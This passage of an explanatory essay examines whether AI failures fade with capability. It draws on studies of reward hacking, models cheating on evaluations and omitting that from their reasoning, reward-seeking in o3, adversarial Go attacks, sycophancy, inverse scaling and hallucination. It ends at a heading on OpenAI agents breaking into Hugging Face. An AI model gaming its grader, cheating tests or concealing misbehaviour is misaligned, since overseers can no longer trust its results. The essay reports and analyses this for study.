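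Without loopholes, the gap between the score and the true value grows from 1.1 to about 3.4, but the true value grows too, so optimizing even this poor measure is worthwhile. When there are loopholes, a system that searches ten options almost never finds one, but a system that searches a million almost always does. Someone who saw only the first two rows would expect a stronger system to do even better.

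In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for this pattern in trained agents. They wrote nine flawed rewards across four simulations: highway traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward, then graded the agents on the true reward. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

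In one traffic simulation, cars on a ramp had to merge onto a highway. The true reward favored short journeys, but the agent's reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and stay there.

Some invented numbers show how holding one car on the ramp can raise the average speed while lengthening the average journey. Suppose 20 cars each have two kilometers to go. If the last car merges, they all drive at 20 meters per second and arrive in 100 seconds. If it waits on the ramp and takes half an hour to arrive, the other 19 can drive at 22 meters per second. The average speed while it waits is 20.9 meters per second, but the average journey takes about 176 seconds.

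| Simulation | Flawed rewards tried | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin doses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The four rewards that did no damage matter as much as the five that did, because they show that a flawed reward need not lead to worse results in a stronger system. In one version of Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's own score as the true reward. Larger networks did better on both rewards because they flew more skillfully and passed more checkpoints. The number of harmful rewards also depends on what one means by "stronger". With the other Riverraid reward, using larger networks did no harm, but training for longer did, after an early period in which the flawed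 and true rewards rose together.

Pan and colleagues deliberately put flaws in the rewards and left them there while the agents improved. Developers usually fix a reward once they notice a problem, so the trend in real products depends on whether they can fix flaws as fast as models find the remaining ones. Sudden changes in behavior make this harder. The smaller traffic agents never parked on the ramp, so tests of those agents would not have exposed the problem.

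### Cheating by frontier models

Developers also train language models on imperfect scores. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey from a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, describes a harmless case from OpenAI. A reward model, which scores other models' answers, gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores began to mention creatures. OpenAI then used their answers to train further models, and several models ended up fixated on creatures. As with the boat, the training worked properly but used a flawed score.

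METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that coding models from several developers were getting impossibly high scores on its tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the setup. The models disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them, so they had not misunderstood what users wanted. In one experiment that MIRI tabulates, reward hacking occurred in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt and 95 percent with a prompt asking for only the methods the task's designer likely intended. The increase may be due to chance, but the request evidently did not reduce reward hacking.

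Models can learn this behavior from loopholes in their training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games, each with a deliberate loophole that the models often learned to exploit without being told to.

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR normally reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR could not establish how capable it was.

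| How METR counts the runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it did not change any of its conclusions as a result.

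A comparison by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did not find a rising trend in cheating, although a new model's record for cheating suggests one. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, analyzes exercises in which a model has to hack into a simulated system within stated limits. Another language model read the records and flagged any step outside those limits. The five models tested came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, which gives a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a range of 8 to 14 percent for the five. These rates are lower bounds, because the monitoring model misses some cases.

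More capable models did not cheat more often in AISI's tests. AISI infers that how a developer trains a model, including its alignment training, strongly influences cheating, alongside the model's capability.

This doesn't contradict Pan and colleagues, who changed an agent's strength but kept its reward the same. AISI's five models differ in training as well as capability, so developers' fixes could have hidden an effect of capability. Five models would also be too few to reveal a moderate trend. Pan and colleagues' result is more relevant to a developer who plans to train a model harder on the same rewards, and AISI's to a customer choosing between products.

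The rate of cheating also depends on how hard the tasks are for the model, so it can change even if the model's willingness to cheat does not. AISI once gave a model a task that was impossible because of a configuration error, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. Suppose a model tries to cheat only on tasks it can't solve honestly, and on a third of those. If it can't solve 30 percent of the tasks, it will try to cheat on 10 percent. A more capable model with the same tendency that can't solve 6 percent will try to cheat on 2 percent. If evaluators then switch to harder tasks and it again can't solve 30 percent, the rate will return to 10 percent.

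Better detection can raise the measured rate too. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehavior was easy to see. OpenAI had refrained from training the model's chain of thought to look innocent, monitored its own use of the model extensively, and told METR about incidents. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. AISI's tests give some grounds for this concern. The models often did not mention their cheating in their chain of thought, and when AISI asked them about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

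Even if failures stayed equally frequent, they could do more harm as systems became more capable. The boat could only lose a race, whereas the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model may also behave well only because it expects a reward. This problem stays hidden as long as the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking and present a way to measure it.

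Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and transcripts. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. Both copies then worked on coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that followed its developers would break the promise more often if it believed the leadership preferred finishing, whereas a reward-seeker would do so more often if it believed the grader rewarded finishing.

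Putting these beliefs in the training documents has an advantage over stating them in the prompt, because a capable model might recognize the prompt as a test. The documents also never describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

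| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The last column shows the odds of a broken promise in the first case (for the late version, 87 to 13) divided by the odds in the second (9 to 91). By this measure, the model's beliefs had far more influence on its behavior late in training than early.

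Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend when the conflict was over something trivial, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader. The preference changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and the leadership and did not involve the grader, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to whatever it read. To check the method, they also trained other models to please a known authority, and it correctly identified that authority.

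This is better evidence than any anecdote about a cheating model, because it has controls and compares versions of one model. But it covers only one training run, mostly on coding tasks, and the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The run included no safety training, so the percentages don't apply directly to the o3 that OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a blog post, describes an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The attempt found no such effect. It was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the result for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers.

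Training can spread a trait that nobody rewards if the trait tends to accompany success. Suppose that a model thinks about its grader in 1 percent of its runs, and that these runs succeed 60 percent of the time while the others succeed 50 percent of the time. If each round of training makes both kinds of run more or less common in proportion to their success, the model will think about the grader in about half of its runs after 25 rounds and in 99 percent after 50. For one round,

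change in s̄ = Cov(R, s) / R̄,

where s is how strongly a run shows the trait, R is the run's reward, Cov is their covariance (positive if they tend to rise together), and a bar marks an average. This is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. In an artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, traits that correlated with reward became more common and traits that correlated negatively became rarer, though the reward function contained neither.

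In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework for measuring such pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to find out which parts of training make misaligned traits more common. The framework predicts that, given the same computing power, more varied training will favor strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

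A toy model from earlier in the year, *Physics of RL*, offers a possible reason. A trick that works in one training environment may be useless in the next, but a model that gets better at working out what graders will reward can use that skill in all of them. This conclusion holds only if reward-seeking helps on average and transfers between environments at least as well as more specific skills do. *Physics of RL* cautions against taking its details too seriously. Honest skills can also be just as general, and one reader gave arithmetic as an example.

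Developers have had some success in limiting the wider effects of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarizes a 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers trained a model in real coding environments where it learned to hack its rewards. The model then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage. Three measures countered this wider misbehavior: preventing the hacking, adding varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", in which the training prompt permits the hack so that the model does not learn it as disobedience. Inoculation prompting limits what a model learns from hacking but may not reduce the hacking itself, and Højmark and colleagues call it a partial remedy.

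Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to teach good behavior directly. They trained models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk. On most of more than 50 alignment benchmarks, these models beat others trained with the same amount of computing power. That is encouraging, but benchmarks are graded, just as training is, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may do well on alignment tests for the same reason it does well in training.

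### Goal misgeneralization

A model can learn the wrong goal even if the reward is exactly right. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents only for reaching the coin, which was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents often missed it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

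During training, "get the coin" and "run to the right" had earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor the first goal over the second. More varied training separates the two goals, and Langosco and colleagues found that agents made the mistake less often if some of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents could find a coin anywhere after training with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of each level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another remedy, an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards there.

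CoinRun is therefore a fairly hopeful example, at least for a designer who knows which two goals to separate. Language models learn from much more varied material than these agents did, which should rule out many crude mistakes of this kind. But a designer who has not thought of the wrong goal can't vary the training to exclude it. Brown and Young (2026) note in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that researchers still lack a principled way to predict how an agent's training will affect its behavior in new environments. They studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features were one of the main influences on that behavior.

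The closest equivalent in language models is reward-seeking, which Højmark and colleagues compare with CoinRun. "Do what the developers want" and "do what the grader rewards" lead to the same behavior whenever the grader is right. When the grader is wrong, training favors the second. Developers can correct a particular mistake by the grader, but they can't make training favor the first goal over the second, as moving the coin did in CoinRun, because no training example gives a higher reward for ignoring the grader. If varied training also favors general strategies such as reward-seeking, it could make this problem worse, even though it worked in CoinRun.

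It is less clear that o3 had a wrong goal in the sense researchers mean. Its behavior depended on its beliefs about the grader, which a simple habit like running to the right would not explain. But Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a reward-seeker values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in one type of situation, so a model might consider graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

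Nobody has measured how goal misgeneralization changes with capability across a range of language models. The rise during o3's training is the best evidence of a trend, but the Olmo result is a reason not to generalize from it. Incident counts would be of little use here even if the catalogs were complete, because an agent can have the wrong goal and not fail until its environment changes, as happened in CoinRun when researchers moved the coin.

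### Superhuman Go programs

Computer programs have been better than any human at Go for years, so Go is a good test of whether great skill removes odd weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs. The opponents won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by getting KataGo to make serious blunders, though they were not good Go players in general. The method also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

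KataGo learned largely by playing against itself, so it became extremely good at the positions that arise between strong players. Its opponents looked for positions that strong players would never reach. An opponent who can create such a position in every game will find KataGo much weaker than its record suggests.

The obvious defense is to train the program against the attack. Wang and colleagues found that versions of KataGo trained this way still had the underlying weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024), some of the same researchers tested three defenses: training on hand-built examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents defeated all three, mostly with variations on the original attack.

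Go should be one of the easier places to fix such a problem, because the rules never change, the programs are very strong, and developers can generate large numbers of games. The failure of these defenses is therefore a bad sign for general agents, which face more varied situations. Defense may still be possible, though, and we can't infer from Go how often people will attack an agent.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe and colleagues, 2025) found that, without specific training against attacks, larger language models were not consistently harder to fool. Larger models needed fewer examples to improve from such training, but the training used more computing power. Attackers also succeeded more often when they used more computing power, and in these experiments they gained more from the extra power than defenders did. Howe and colleagues think that large, well-trained models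 might eventually reverse that advantage.

The weakness has persisted even as systems became much better at ordinary tasks, but the evidence does not show that it grows as they improve. A longer list of successful attacks would not be enough to show this, because many more people now look for them.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is partly a form of specification gaming in which people's ratings of answers are the imperfect score. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known early measurement in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They gave models a short biography of an imaginary user, then a question the user would probably have an opinion on. Larger models gave the user's preferred answer more often. The largest, with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), matched the user's view in more than 90 percent of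 its answers to questions about philosophy and language research. Models not trained on human ratings behaved much the same way, which suggests that the ratings were not the only cause.

Part of this trend may reflect greater ability, because a model has to work out the user's view from the biography before it can flatter them. A small model that can't do this will agree with the user about half the time on a question with two answers, even if it is just as inclined to flatter. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that has become more sycophantic from one that has become better at working out users' views, though the result for the user is the same.

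The trend was fairly easy to change. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), Wei and colleagues at Google found that sycophancy also increased with size in models of up to 540 billion parameters. They then reduced it with a small amount of extra training on artificial examples in which the truth of a claim was unrelated to the user's opinion of it.

Such repairs don't necessarily last. In April 2025, OpenAI released a flattering update to GPT-4o, although it knew about the problem and had released less flattering models before. It withdrew the update within days. When it released GPT-5 that August, it reported that sycophantic replies had dropped from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent on prompts designed to elicit them.

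Other tests from the same year were less favorable. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or harming someone. Agreeing that a user was right to lie to a friend is a subtler failure than praising a terrible business plan, and a developer can reduce one without affecting the other.

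Public complaints about flattery are a poor guide to whether it is getting worse. They became far more common after the GPT-4o episode, but by then journalists and users had learned to look for flattery, and hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots every week. Controlled tests are more informative, but they measure different things and can't be combined into a single trend. They show that larger models no longer reliably flatter users more, because what a developer rewards can matter more than size.

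## Which failures fade with capability, and which depend on how a system is deployed?

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's timeline includes an assistant from 2011 that responded to "call me an ambulance" by calling the user Ambulance. The assistant misunderstood the request, whereas OpenAI's boat exploited a flawed reward. A more capable assistant would have understood. The early catalogs contain many such failures of competence, which tend to fade as systems improve. Nobody recorded how often the assistant got such requests wrong, so we can't tell how fast this failure faded. Other failures depend at least as much on who uses a system, what they use it for, and how much they trust it as on its capability.

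### Puzzles that models could not do

Researchers have published figures from two dates for some failures of competence. The image models that researchers tested in 2023 already very rarely labeled people as animals, the mistake behind the Google Photos incident. Two more examples come from benchmarks run by the ARC Prize Foundation, which looks for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-2, a test-taker studies a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, the test-taker plays small games without instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal.

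| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (winner of the 2025 competition) | 91% (winner of the 2026 competition) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives the earlier score for both benchmarks, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the new winner's score on ARC-AGI-2. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another high-scoring entry, which reached 87 percent on the competition's public leaderboard using an open model on four graphics cards with no internet access. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 had scored 3 percent, a result so low that *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats it as noise.

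Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and a model needs a, the model scores roughly (h/a)² for that level, so a model that takes twice as many actions scores 25 percent. Testers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline, and a model that finished at that point would still score 4 percent. The scores below 1 percent in March therefore mean that models were failing to finish most levels, rather than finishing them slowly. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the official setup, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent for the next model in September. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 percent on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 percent, according to two posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain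 Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

"AI cannot do X" is a risky forecast partly because people have to choose X from the things AI can't do yet. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the ARC tasks as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". A score near zero at launch is largely a result of that choice, and it gives little indication of how long the tasks will stay hard. Before the launch, the designers at ARC Prize expected that an AI able to solve the games might still need many more actions than a person. But on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

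A low score may also reflect how researchers ran the model. On a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1 percent with software that outside researchers had written for such games. On another game, it scored zero both ways. The official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one setting that kept the reasoning and another that summarized older material when the record grew too long. A failed attempt shows only that a model did not succeed under particular conditions, and a single success under other conditions refutes the claim that the model can't do the task.

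Publishing a failure also gives developers a target. They can generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the correct ones. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, because Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of colors in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to this style of puzzle. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, called GPT-6 Astra impressive. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) considers the key question to be how robust its new abilities are, and he expects plenty of trouble on open-ended real-world tasks.

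Frontier models still fail through lack of competence, but mostly on harder tasks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes an audit of 6,028 attempts by three frontier models across 45 benchmarks. The most common problems were wrong facts, faulty algorithms and changes that broke hidden tests. The models also occasionally made trivial mistakes, such as syntax errors or not submitting a file. Because the audit concentrated on failures at hard tasks, it shows the kinds of errors models make but not how often they make them.

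According to the ARC Prize Foundation, current methods can automate a domain if the model knows enough about it and software can check the answers exactly. Failures in such domains will probably fade first. For example, an agent that writes code that doesn't run will probably improve sooner than one that gives poor advice about a divorce, because no program can grade the advice.

### Trends that reverse

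Some failures become more common as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The judges tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, the largest trained with about 100,000 times as much computing power as the smallest. Some of the models were private, so contestants could not tailor their entries to them. Of 99 entries, 11 won third prizes, and none qualified for a second prize or the grand prize.

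People find the winning tasks easy. In one, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, typo included, and larger models more often corrected the typo. McKenzie and colleagues think that larger models rely more on the text they learned from and less on the prompt. They propose three other causes:

- Models imitate faulty reasoning from their training text.
- The task contains an easier one that distracts from it. For example, someone inserts "not" into ordinary quiz questions, and the model answers the original question.
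- The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading. In one task, every good bet in the examples happens to win and every bad bet happens to lose, so a model may judge the final bet by its outcome instead of its odds.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance declined steadily on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout. Adding a single worked example to the prompt ended the steady decline on those four tasks.

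The quiz questions illustrate a likely reason. Suppose each question has two possible answers. A small model can process neither the question nor the "not", so it answers at random and gets 50 percent right. A medium-sized model can identify the answer to the original question 80 percent of the time but ignores the "not", so it gets 20 percent right. A large model can identify the original answer 95 percent of the time and takes the "not" into account 90 percent of the time, so it gets 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86 percent right. Someone who tested only the first two models would have predicted that larger ones would be very bad at negation.

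The real recoveries were less complete than this. The largest PaLM model did only about as well as guessing on the negated questions, and on several tasks it was no better than the smallest. Performance can also improve with scale and then decline, as it did on a winning task that tests whether a model ignores later instructions when the user has told it to. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which giving models more time to reason, a newer way of improving them, lowers their accuracy.

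Most catalogs cover a few years and therefore a narrow range of capability. A type of failure that becomes rarer over that range may return, as one did when Pan and colleagues' larger traffic agents learned to park on the ramp. If a failure is becoming more common, the next generation of models may still make it less often. To judge whether a trend will continue, a forecaster needs some explanation for it, such as models ignoring the word "not".

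### Fabricated facts

Language models sometimes make up facts, quotations and sources, which researchers call hallucination. Models with more knowledge should do this less, because they can answer more questions without guessing. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that hallucination persists because training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

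Their point follows from the way most tests award marks. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect p points from guessing and zero from declining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer instead cost k points, guessing would be worth p − k(1 − p), which is positive only when

p > k / (1 + k).

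If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and abstaining scores zero, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, so training on their ratings also discourages models from expressing uncertainty.

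OpenAI's own figures from 2025 show a newer model making about two thirds fewer false statements than an older one, while giving slightly fewer right answers. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and declined to answer 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined the other 52 percent. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher.

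Giving a model access to documents does not remove the problem. *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, from August 2026, examines three systems in which several agents search for sources, summarize them and write a report. The "researcher" agent in Nvidia's AI-Q misrepresented or wrongly cited its sources in 70.8 percent of samples. Hallucinations made up 79 percent of those mistakes, or about 56 percent of all samples. Agents that summarized a single document made the fewest mistakes.

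Capability does seem to help, however. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports on eight combinations of model and software that each attempted 100 research tasks. The combinations differed most in how much they fabricated, which the paper attributes to differences in the models' capability. But more knowledge would not fix the most common problem, "uncorrected self-awareness", which appeared in 82.5 percent of the analyses and evidently means that an agent recognized a flaw in its work and left it there.

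These tests measure different things, so they don't show a trend from 2025 to 2026. They suggest that fabrication will not simply fade as models improve, the way failures on the ARC puzzles did. Developers can reduce it without making a model more capable, as the SimpleQA figures show. They can also keep rewarding guesses as capability grows.

### Accidents or wrong goals

If a capable system fails, it might do so by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by doing something different and senseless each time. The second would look more like an industrial accident. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, tried to measure which kind of error dominates. They split a model's error into two parts:

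error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance is the part that changes. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all of it bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

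The researchers gave each task at least 30 times to models such as Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about an AI's attitude to things like being disconnected. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

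| What changed | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|
| Longer reasoning or more actions | Rose in every setting |
| Larger Qwen3 model, easy questions | Fell |
| Larger Qwen3 model, hardest questions | Stayed level or rose, with a noisy trend |
| Larger network, artificial task | Rose |
| Averaging several answers (o4-mini) | Fell |

The result for reasoning length is the strongest. Models reason for longer on hard questions, so difficulty could have explained the result. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question and found that longer attempts were less consistent, though about equally accurate. One critic suggests that a longer chain of argument can make more answers look plausible. In that case, the pattern would come partly from the questions, not only from the models.

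The result for size drew more criticism. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM points out that error-incoherence in Google's Gemma 3 models fell with size on four of five groups of questions. The definition is also easy to misread. A model that almost never errs can score close to 1 if its few errors vary, while a broken program that gives the same answer to everything scores 0. A model with a high score can therefore still be very good at pursuing a goal. One of the researchers later agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent".

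Extrapolating to much longer tasks is risky as well. Hägele and colleagues note that random errors build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them, but consistent errors also build up, and in the simplest case they do so faster. Suppose each step adds a consistent error of 1 and an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10. After T steps, the squared bias is T² and the variance is 100T. Variance makes up 91 percent of the expected squared error after 10 steps but only 9 percent after 1,000. Real agents can notice and correct both kinds of error, so this example shows only that extrapolating is risky.

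The study also provides little evidence about the failures that MIRI and METR describe, in which models exploit flawed rewards. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers and believe that the training objectives were not seriously flawed. Where an objective is flawed, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve, because training removes other errors but not that bias. They conclude that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention. Their results are some evidence against a capable model acquiring a stable goal that nobody trained into it, but not against a model consistently pursuing a badly chosen reward.

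Whether a model's errors are independent affects which safeguards work. If three copies of a model each err independently 10 percent of the time, a majority vote reduces the error rate to 2.8 percent, but voting doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes. You can seldom tell from a catalog entry which case applies, because finding out requires rerunning the task.

### Failures that follow use

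In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after face recognition software matched his driver's license photograph to a frame of surveillance video. Better software makes fewer such mistakes per comparison, but the total number of mistakes also depends on how many photographs the police search. Suppose the chance of confusing any two people is one in a million. A search of 10 million photographs will produce about ten false matches. If a better system cuts the chance to one in 10 million and the police start searching 100 million photographs, they will still get about ten.

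A false facial recognition match leads to a wrongful arrest only if officers act on it without enough other evidence. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a match alone. That rule reduces wrongful arrests without changing the software.

The harm from invented court citations also depends on someone trusting the output. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. A better model invents fewer cases, but lawyers may then use it more and check it less.

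| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs drafted with AI | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that contain an invented case | 20% | 2% |
| Share of those that the lawyer fails to catch | 5% | 50% |
| Briefs filed with an invented case | 10 | 100 |

The better model makes a tenth as many errors per brief, but the chance that a brief reaches the court with an invented case is still 1 percent, and the total number of such briefs is ten times higher. If lawyers had kept checking as carefully as before, the total would have stayed at 10. Greater use can outweigh a lower error rate even when checking doesn't lapse, as happened in 2025, when reported driverless-car crashes nearly doubled while the rate per mile fell.

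Companies can also misplace their trust. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that systematic testing would have caught such a failure by showing that the chatbot's confidence did not match its accuracy. A more capable chatbot might have answered correctly, but the airline could also have had the existing one refer refund questions to staff.

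Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, use case studies like these to argue that "deployed AI systems often do not work". They think scholars, journalists and policymakers too often debate whether a system's values are right before asking whether it works. In their account, people may build a system haphazardly, use it indiscriminately or promote it deceptively, and only the first is an engineering problem.

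Some vendors sell systems for tasks that no system could do. Suppose a company offers software that predicts from a photograph of someone's face whether they will commit a crime. If faces carry no information about future crimes, then

P(crime | photograph) = P(crime),

and the best possible model can do no better than give everyone the average probability. More computing power or data will not change this. Progress elsewhere could even make such products easier to sell, since buyers who have seen AI solve hard problems may find the claim more believable.

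General-purpose models make it harder to know what a product can do. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warns that confusion about a model's abilities can lead people to rely on it too heavily, and that misleading advertising could become a substantial source of risk. Some problems appear only in real conditions, so even good tests before release can miss them. Benchmark scores are less helpful for predicting such failures than knowing who will use a system, what they have been led to expect and who checks its work.

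Incentives help explain why these failures can persist even after systems become more competent. A developer whose model fails at a well-known puzzle is embarrassed and so has a strong reason to fix it. But when Williams went to jail because of software the police had chosen, the harm fell on him rather than on the police or the vendor. Fines and damages shift some of the consequences to the people who decide how to use a system, which gives lawyers a reason to check their citations even when the model is usually right.

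## Did the catalogs foretell how general agents have failed?

General agents did not exist when Yampolskiy first cited failures of narrow systems as evidence about them. Now they do, and some have failed badly enough to test the forecasts. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models.

### The Hugging Face incident

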